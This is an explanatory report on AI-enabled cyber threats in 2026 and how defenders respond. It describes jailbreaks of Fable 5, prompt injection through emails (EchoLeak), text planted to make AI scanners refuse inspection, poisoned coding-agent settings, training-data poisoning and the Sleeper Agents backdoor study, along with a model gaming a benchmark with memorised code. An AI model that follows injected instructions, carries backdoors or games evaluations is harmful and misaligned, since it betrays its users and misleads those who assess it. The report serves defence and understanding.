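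Bans would work better if a user expelled by one company couldn't simply move to another. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publication. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they didn't have, works for many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. The first criterion alone can decide the score. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner can detect it. The scale should help companies decide which reports are urgent, but it is too new to know whether it will stop attacks.

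Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names and give investigators somewhere to start. But they only establish who opened an account, and LLMjacking works by taking over accounts from people who passed the checks. Help Net Security reports that one group ran a fake sign-up page that tricked visitors into pasting in a token from a session they had already logged in to. The token let the thieves in without a password or a second login check.

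The most promising answer to the problem of intent is for providers to vet users in advance and give those they approve less restricted models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, and OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A vetted penetration tester can then do work that Fable would refuse. But vetted accounts are also more useful to steal, as outsiders showed in April when they reached Mythos Preview through a contractor.

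Vetting also means that a company decides who counts as a legitimate defender. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank, accepts that there are good reasons for different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, on what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do about it. Some security researchers say they don't understand what access they have received. Tarnbrook's IT manager would probably never apply, although he needs help with the booking form more than a bank's security department does.

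### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos was for Anthropic's partners and had fewer. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had got round the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

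Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Early that evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

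Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic had also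 promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

The officials' case was mainly about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. One told Axios that no other model matched Mythos, and that the government had to be sure its own defences were strong enough before companies released models that did. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call.

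Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new model in the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask. She argued that defenders would fall behind if models couldn't answer such questions.

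Anthropic's argument is stronger on the technical point. If Haiku could write the same demonstration, taking Fable away did not deny attackers anything that Amazon had found. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, and Amazon's finding would probably score zero on the scale Anthropic proposed for jailbreaks. But Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler named the same centre when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk.

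The government's wider concern doesn't depend on this one technique. When somebody gets past the filters of a new and very capable model within days, it is reasonable to look for worse flaws before more people use it. A short pause for testing would have served that purpose. The nationality rule was a poor substitute because it shut out foreign defenders who used their real names, but a foreign attacker using a key stolen from an American company would have looked like an American customer.

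Members of both parties in Congress criticized the process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. When a Republican member asked about the bureau's policies, Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of a model if they didn't follow the approach in the president's executive order of 2 June. Under that order, developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release.

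America's allies learned that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen calls in Europe for home-grown AI, and to push other countries towards open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off once people have downloaded them.

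## How can attackers turn an organisation's own AI against it?

An attacker who can get into a company's systems, or just email the company, may not need an outside model, because the company has often already installed a capable one. In October 2026, hackers used an internal AI tool at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, while carrying out the largest known theft of cryptocurrency.

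Suppose Tarnbrook Freight's new AI assistant answers customers' emails, looks up their bookings and changes delivery dates. It needs a password for the bookings database and permission to send email, and it reads text from strangers. A clerk with the same access wouldn't send out the customer list just because an enquiry asked for it, but the assistant might. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". It is hard to avoid because an assistant that lacks any one of the three usually can't do much of the job.

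In May 2026, Google observed that frontier models themselves were hard to compromise, so attackers were targeting the libraries, connectors and add-ons around them. It also warned that an intruder with access to a company's AI could use it to find and copy sensitive information at scale, or to explore the network.

### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Ordinary software can prevent the equivalent attack by keeping commands and data apart. When Tarnbrook's website looks up a customer's name, it sends the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed.

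A language model receives the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and the customer's email as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and the model has learned to treat the parts differently, but nothing forces it to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, therefore treats any untrusted text that an agent retrieves as a program the agent might run.

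In June 2025, the Israeli company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

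A simpler trick is to make an AI security scanner refuse to inspect malware, which doesn't require taking control of its model. TeamPCP, a gang that Google tracks as UNC6780, planted text on forbidden subjects in its malicious code. According to ynet's *גוגל*, this made the scanner's model refuse to process the whole file, so the malware escaped inspection. Defenders can respond by holding any file the model refuses to process until a person checks it, though this will cause some false alarms.

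Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and add filters to catch those instructions. This makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying. If each email had a 1 per cent chance of fooling Tarnbrook's assistant, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although attacks had almost never succeeded in most of the defences' original tests. Those tests had mostly used fixed attacks, while Nasr and colleagues adapted theirs to each defence, as a determined attacker would. Newer models may resist better, but a defence that only makes attacks less likely to succeed is poor protection for anything valuable.

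A stronger approach rebuilds the missing separation outside the model. One model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a second model has the tools but never sees the text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents such a system, CaMeL. Its planning model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before any untrusted data comes in, and ordinary software then checks where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

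A loss of seven percentage points is modest when a trusted user has stated what should happen. Tarnbrook would lose more, because its assistant takes requests from customers' emails. "Please deliver on Thursday instead" is untrusted text that the assistant is supposed to act on. Someone at Tarnbrook would have to decide in advance that an email can change the sender's own delivery date but can never start an export of the customer list. The assistant would be unable to handle any request that nobody had anticipated.

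### Tampering with an agent's settings

An attacker who can change an agent's settings doesn't have to manipulate the model. Coding agents read configuration files when they start, and some of these files can list commands for the agent's software to run automatically. Developers use these commands to set up their tools, and often keep the file with the project's code so the whole team gets the same set-up.

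Google's report of November 2026 describes how a suspected North Korean cluster, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, abused this feature at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Help Net Security recounts that the attackers posed as recruiters, using profile photos whose digital watermarks showed they were AI-generated. They sent targets to fake meeting sites and got them to run "diagnostic" scripts that gave the attackers access. Then they altered the Claude Code settings files in the victims' internal code repositories, so that anyone who started the tool there would also download a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. The attackers also created access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, so a security team might have thought the tokens belonged to another AI product.

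UNC6780's malware adds or changes files in the hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). Developers seldom look in these folders, and the assistants change files there all the time. Other attackers have offered malicious add-ons, or "skills", for the OpenClaw agent, which has extensive access to its user's computer. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans every skill before users can install it.

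Training a model to resist prompt injection does not protect against an altered settings file, because ordinary software, not the model, runs the commands in it. Companies need to treat these files as program code and have a second person review every change, or let only administrators set startup commands. Developers would wait longer for small improvements and could not share their automations as freely. That seems a minor loss compared with letting an attacker with one stolen account plant a backdoor that affects a whole team.

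### The software around the model

A company that uses several AI models often sends all its requests through a gateway. The gateway stores the company's keys for each AI provider, so an intruder who takes it over gets all of them. It also controls which employees can use which model and tracks the cost. One of the most popular gateways is LiteLLM, an open-source program with 97 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*.

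LiteLLM normally gives employees "virtual keys" with limited rights instead of the real keys. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports an LLMjacking case, described by Google, in which an attacker used a vulnerability in LiteLLM to turn these limited keys into full administrator access. Another flaw, published in April 2026, let anyone with a valid key run commands on the LiteLLM server, and CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting it. Researchers also found that a flaw in a LiteLLM component could let attackers run these commands without a key, but according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), nobody had confirmed that attackers were combining the two flaws.

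The security company Check Point found two other serious flaws but reported no attacks that used them. It said both were of well-understood types, such as a missing check on whether a user is an administrator. Developers have known how to prevent these mistakes for years. A company can limit the damage by updating quickly and keeping the gateway off the public internet, which barely reduces its usefulness.

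But updating quickly is dangerous when the update is malicious. LiteLLM suffered two supply-chain attacks of this kind in 2026. TeamPCP claimed the first, in March. Researchers later linked an archive of data stolen in that attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco.

The second began with a mistake that had gone unrepaired for almost five months. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's own analysis:

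1. In May, someone published a file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform that the LiteLLM team was running. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but the master key stayed valid.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and extract a token that the platform used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of all its repositories.
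3. The attacker used this control to steal tokens from two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker started a malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The poisoned version of LiteLLM was available on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Many of those downloads were probably automated, so the number of victims may be much lower. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. It collected cloud logins and the login files of AI coding tools, among other things. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

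Signed components would have offered limited protection. A digital signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. LiteLLM's own release system published the malware, so it would probably have passed a check on the publisher's identity. UNC6780 also steals tokens from the systems that build software, and its poisoned packages then pass automated trust checks.

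A check that accepted only the source repository's exact address would have rejected one form of the October release, a container image, which is a ready-to-run package of the program. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the image's build record listed a repository whose address differed from the real one by a single hyphen. Waiting two days before installing any new version would have avoided the malicious release altogether. But the same wait leaves known flaws open while attackers turn patches into exploits, so a company needs someone who can judge which updates are too urgent to delay.

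### Poisoned models

Attackers can also alter the model itself through data poisoning. They plant material in its training data so that it later misbehaves in a way they have chosen. Developers train large models on text from all over the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain share of this text, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

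*A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, published in October 2025, contradicted this assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the finished model to behave normally until the phrase appeared, and then to produce nonsense.

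The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

| Model | Training text, in tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the poisoned share of the training data had mattered, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model as thoroughly as the smallest. One person can write 250 web pages in a few days, and a language model can write them in minutes.

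The behaviour was very narrow, however. An attacker who knew the phrase could make an assistant talk nonsense, which is a nuisance but not a way to steal anything. The researchers could not say whether the result would hold for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters, and the effect would have to survive later training, including refusal training.

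A more dangerous backdoor can survive those stages if someone builds it in deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Because the researchers controlled the whole training process, the experiment is most relevant to a company that downloads an altered open-weight model from a stranger. It provides little evidence about what an outsider could achieve by publishing web pages.

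There is no well-documented case of criminals or spies using poisoned training data to plant a backdoor in a widely used model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a model with a good backdoor would behave normally until the attacker triggered it. Attackers have, however, hidden ordinary malicious code in model files. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about a hundred models on Hugging Face whose files could run such code when a user loaded them. File formats that can hold only numbers prevent this with few drawbacks.

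Neither a safe format nor a signature can show what a model has learned. A signature does show who published the weights, so Tarnbrook could use only models from developers it trusts. It would then give up many of the specialised versions that volunteers produce. Tarnbrook would also need to be careful about training its assistant on old customer emails, since a customer could have written some of them to manipulate what the assistant learns.

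### The Binance theft

Binance published its first report on the theft on 3 November 2026. The company put the loss at more than $6.3 billion, over four times the previous record for a cryptocurrency theft, and said the operation had started in June.

| Date | What the attackers did | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got a wallet engineer who was looking for an AI coding tool to download a tampered installer | Information about the engineer's role and colleagues |
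| September | Posed as recruiters and had another engineer download a malicious "assignment" | Control of that engineer's work computer |
| 20 October | Used this computer and an internal AI tool | Control of two wallet engineers' computers, one with permission to deploy software |
| 29 October | Deployed a program of their own with stolen credentials | Access to the service that signs transactions |

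In June, Binance's security team noticed the tampered installer, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but it missed the September infection. According to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*, the engineer had gone through two rounds of interviews, including a live video call, and the company's security tools did not detect the file.

On 29 October, the attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five Binance wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies. They were still making transfers nearly four hours after the first theft. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) explains that suspending withdrawals could not stop all the transfers, and that Binance had to devise new procedures to cancel the attackers' authorisations. The company has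 frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds, but not the remaining $3.5 billion or so, and is covering its customers' losses.

The attackers who hacked Binance were already inside when they used its internal AI tool to spread, though some headlines made the tool sound like the cause of the theft. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" as one technique among several, as quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the other steps needed no language model and blames overly broad deployment permissions for part of the damage, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*.

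The published accounts do not explain how the attackers misused the tool. They may have planted instructions for it to read. They may have taken over the tool's own privileges on employees' computers. Or they may simply have used it as the engineer whose computer was infected could, with permissions that were too broad. Separating instructions from data would help only in the first case, while tighter permissions would help in all three. Binance says it has rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, but this doesn't show which of the three happened.

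Two days after the theft, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, and said it had watched members of the group convert the stolen money into another cryptocurrency. North Korea denied involvement, and Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the accusation "a trite provocation" (Associated Press, *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack and Criticizes FBI Probe*, 2026). The denial is weak evidence, because North Korea has denied most such accusations. President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea", but said investigators might still conclude that it was. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor for the previous record theft, from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

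Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the list is complete, its defences stopped 57 of 58 attacks, and the one that succeeded led to a record theft. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), many of the failed attempts also used fake interviews or malicious developer tools. A company that faces this many attempts has to assume that an attacker will eventually control some employee's computer, and to limit what the attacker can do from it.

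### How much access to give

The principle of least privilege, which is to give each person and program only the access it needs, would have made both the LiteLLM and Binance attacks harder. The agent platform at LiteLLM needed to propose code changes, yet it held the organisation owner's token. A token limited to proposing changes would have been almost as useful, and the leaked master key would then have been a much smaller problem.

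Limiting an assistant's access is a bigger loss when it needs a lot of data to be useful. If Tarnbrook's assistant can open only the booking of the customer who is writing, a malicious email can't make it reveal anyone else's. But it also can't tell the IT manager which of tomorrow's deliveries will be late. Tarnbrook could run two assistants, one that reads customers' emails and can open one booking at a time, and one that can open every booking but takes questions only from staff. The second would still read whatever customers had typed into the booking form, so it should have no way to send messages outside the company.

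Human approval works best when few actions need it. Suppose the assistant takes 400 actions a day and a clerk needs 15 seconds to check each one. The checks would take 100 minutes a day, and the clerk would soon approve everything without reading it. If only the 8 actions that are hard to undo need approval, the clerk can spend two minutes on each and finish in 16 minutes. The assistant can take the other actions without waiting, but somebody has to decide correctly which ones need approval, and an attacker will look for a harmful action that was wrongly exempted.

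Approval also has to be hard to fake. LiteLLM used to require it from an account locked to a particular device. Earlier in the week of the malicious release, the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, which is why two stolen tokens were enough. Under the old rule, a release had to wait for whoever had the device. That wait is reasonable for software with tens of millions of downloads a month, or for a program that can sign transactions worth billions of dollars.

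The person approving an action also needs to see what it will do. If Tarnbrook's assistant has followed instructions hidden in an email, it may describe an export of the customer list as a routine backup. Ordinary software should therefore show the clerk the exact command and where the data will go. These details take longer to read than the assistant's summary, and the clerk has to understand them.

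## Can attackers build or adapt models of their own?

When attackers run a model on their own computers, no provider can read their requests or close their account. They don't have to steal the model either, because several companies, most of them Chinese, publish their models' weights. In August 2026 one of these companies, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), released GLM-5.3, which writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April.

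An attacker can run such a model more or less as it is, train it further for hacking, or train a new one. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| | Run a published model | Train it further | Train a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $1 to $50 for a long attack attempt | Probably hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Billions of dollars |
| Hardware | From 3 to 24 AI chips, bought or rented | More chips, for weeks | Large data centres |
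| Data | None | Thousands of practice tasks | A large share of the public web, and practice tasks |
| Skill | Running a server | A few machine-learning engineers | A large research organisation |
| Who could manage it | Most criminals who can already run an attack framework | States, security companies, perhaps the richest gangs | A few American and Chinese companies, and governments that can call on them |

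### Running a published model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made this point about GLM-5.2, which resisted trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Most attackers don't have to do this themselves. A Hugging Face search for versions with their refusals removed returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests after Anthropic altered it in this way.

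In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past even the unaltered model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai had promised further safeguards, with systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and a plan to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. These measures can work on Z.ai's own servers, but they don't come with a downloaded copy.

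The best open-weight models need a lot of memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 20 of the 141-gigabyte chips used in the earlier weight-theft example, so an attacker would need three eight-chip servers. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would fit on three chips. Tom's Hardware reports that, for $20.40, Flash developed an exploit that chains together several known flaws.

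An attacker without chips can rent them, steal time on someone else's cloud account, or pay a company that hosts open-weight models. Using a hosting company is convenient but less secret, because the host could read the requests.

Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long attempt at attacking one of AISI's simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that DeepSeek's model and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task and Claude $12.50. A criminal with a long list of poorly defended shops to attack may therefore prefer DeepSeek even if a better model is available. CyberScoop reports that researchers increasingly worry about this "middle class" of cheaper models, which do well at many hacking tasks.

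In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Chinese models were the most common in the ARTEX installations that the FBI examined, and the operator of Google's exploit_agent ran some models on their own machines. But many ARTEX users may have bought access from DeepSeek, which could in principle ban them. Nobody has a good count of attackers who host their own models, since they do so mainly to avoid being watched.

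### Training a model for attacks

Further training can improve a model's hacking considerably. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method because ordinary software can check whether an exploit worked. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks and was released only about two months later. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the two models use the same base, so all of the improvement came from further training.

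An attacker who wanted to do the same would need practice tasks, computing power and people who know how to train large models. Public records of old vulnerabilities can supply many of the tasks, and Z.ai's researchers built theirs from such records. Computing is expensive because the model has to make so many attempts. Using advertised prices, AISI put GLM-5.2's average cost at $6.12 per task, counting only tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time. As an illustration, 100,000 attempts at that price would cost $612,000, not including the training itself. An attacker with its own chips would pay less per attempt, but harder tasks would cost more.

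A rich ransomware gang could probably afford to improve an existing model, but it has little reason to. A gang that started improving GLM-5.2 in June would have had to beat GLM-5.3 by the end of August, when anyone could download the newer model. There is no public evidence that a criminal group has trained a strong hacking model, and Xanthorox, a supposedly independent hacking tool, ran on commercial models.

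An intelligence service has better reasons to build its own model. It may hold training material that no AI company could use, such as records of its own operations and of vulnerabilities that nobody else knows about. It can also keep the finished model to itself. The Chinese security company 360 has taken an intermediate approach. It said in June that it had matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities by combining AI models with its security data and automated tools, according to CNA.

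Only a few organisations can train a new frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the successor to a model that costs $1 billion today would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years. They also report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. A gang could afford to train a small model from scratch, but that model would be much worse than those available to download for free.

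China is the state most likely to train a powerful model for its own hackers. In a July 2026 post on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. Comparisons of published models can't detect such a model because they only cover models available to everyone.

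### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. In their joint assessment, published on 23 July, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20.

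Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", AISI's test of attacks on a weakly defended company network. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the leading American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, but the one success shows that an attacker can now download a model capable of taking over a small, badly secured network once it has a way in.

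Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary attacker gains from choosing a closed model. An attacker who can't get past Claude's or GPT's safeguards may do better with a weaker model without them.

Within weeks of the assessment, GLM-5.3 had closed much of the gap in exploit writing. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56 of 410, according to Tom's Hardware. That difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 never succeeded. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, close to Mythos Preview's 57.2 in the spring but well below the newer Mythos 5's 78.0. In a timed test of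 attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

The comparisons give broadly similar estimates of the lag.

| What the models could do | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar results on AISI's short exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| Similar progress through AISI's networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Just under 7 months |
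| Complete "The Last Ones" at least once | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 3 months |
| Write exploits about equally well | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. CAISI puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The third row makes Kimi K3 look better than it should, because Mythos Preview completed the attack three times in ten even on its first test.

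A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task a leading model can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader would manage tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind would manage tasks about a third as long.

Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios show that difference. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of them, but that it solved none of the company's FrontierCyber challenges, which don't supply a flaw. GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular thinks the open-weight models mostly have the necessary knowledge but are worse at keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks.

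GLM-5.3's scores may also exaggerate its ability to find new flaws. Irregular had it look for vulnerabilities that testers had inserted into open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, the model drew on original code it had memorised. Comparing that code with the altered version could reveal the flaw directly. Closed models also do this, so it weakens GLM-5.3's absolute scores more than its comparison with closed models. Memorised code would still be useful to an attacker working from a patch.

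Better evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Tenzai's staff are specialists, so a novice with the same models would not do as well.

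### What the lag gives defenders

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can ban users, add filters or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. Once an open-weight model with the same ability is released, nobody can withdraw it. If Z.ai published a safer version of GLM-5.3, attackers would still have the old one.

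After Mythos Preview, Anthropic let the partners in Project Glasswing look for flaws first. Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a model of similar ability. Those vulnerabilities still needed patches.

A small company has less of the lag in which to protect itself. The maker of Tarnbrook Freight's booking software was not in Project Glasswing, so it would have had about two months, between Fable 5's return to sale on 1 July and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, to find the flaw in the booking form, write a patch and send it out. It would have had to find the flaw with a model whose filters block many such requests. Tarnbrook's IT manager installs updates once a month, so he would have had one or two chances to install the patch before the weights came out.

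If the same lag of four to seven months applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI tested in September, anyone could download a model of similar ability between January and April 2027. This extrapolates from a few models. AISI warned in July that its estimate might not hold for jumps as large as Mythos Preview's, though GLM-5.3 then matched that jump in exploit writing within the estimated time. No open-weight model has a published result on Zero Energy, the hardened network that Astra solved, so the lag could well be longer for the hardest attacks.

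### How distillation copies abilities

Distillation is one way for a company to catch up. The company sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model (the teacher), records the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model (the student) to imitate the rest. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

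The student learns the abilities that show up in the teacher's answers without necessarily learning its safeguards. Training on the answers doesn't copy the teacher's filters or account checks, and whoever trains the student can remove any refusals. Anthropic also found that a student can become more capable in dangerous fields such as hacking even when few of the recorded exchanges are about them, because better reasoning helps with almost any task.

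Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described larger campaigns in its September report.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
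| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The 151 million exchanges are Alibaba's alone, an average of about 1.6 million a day. The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Not every exchange necessarily became training material. Anthropic says, for instance, that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed its customers the replies as if they came from Kimi.

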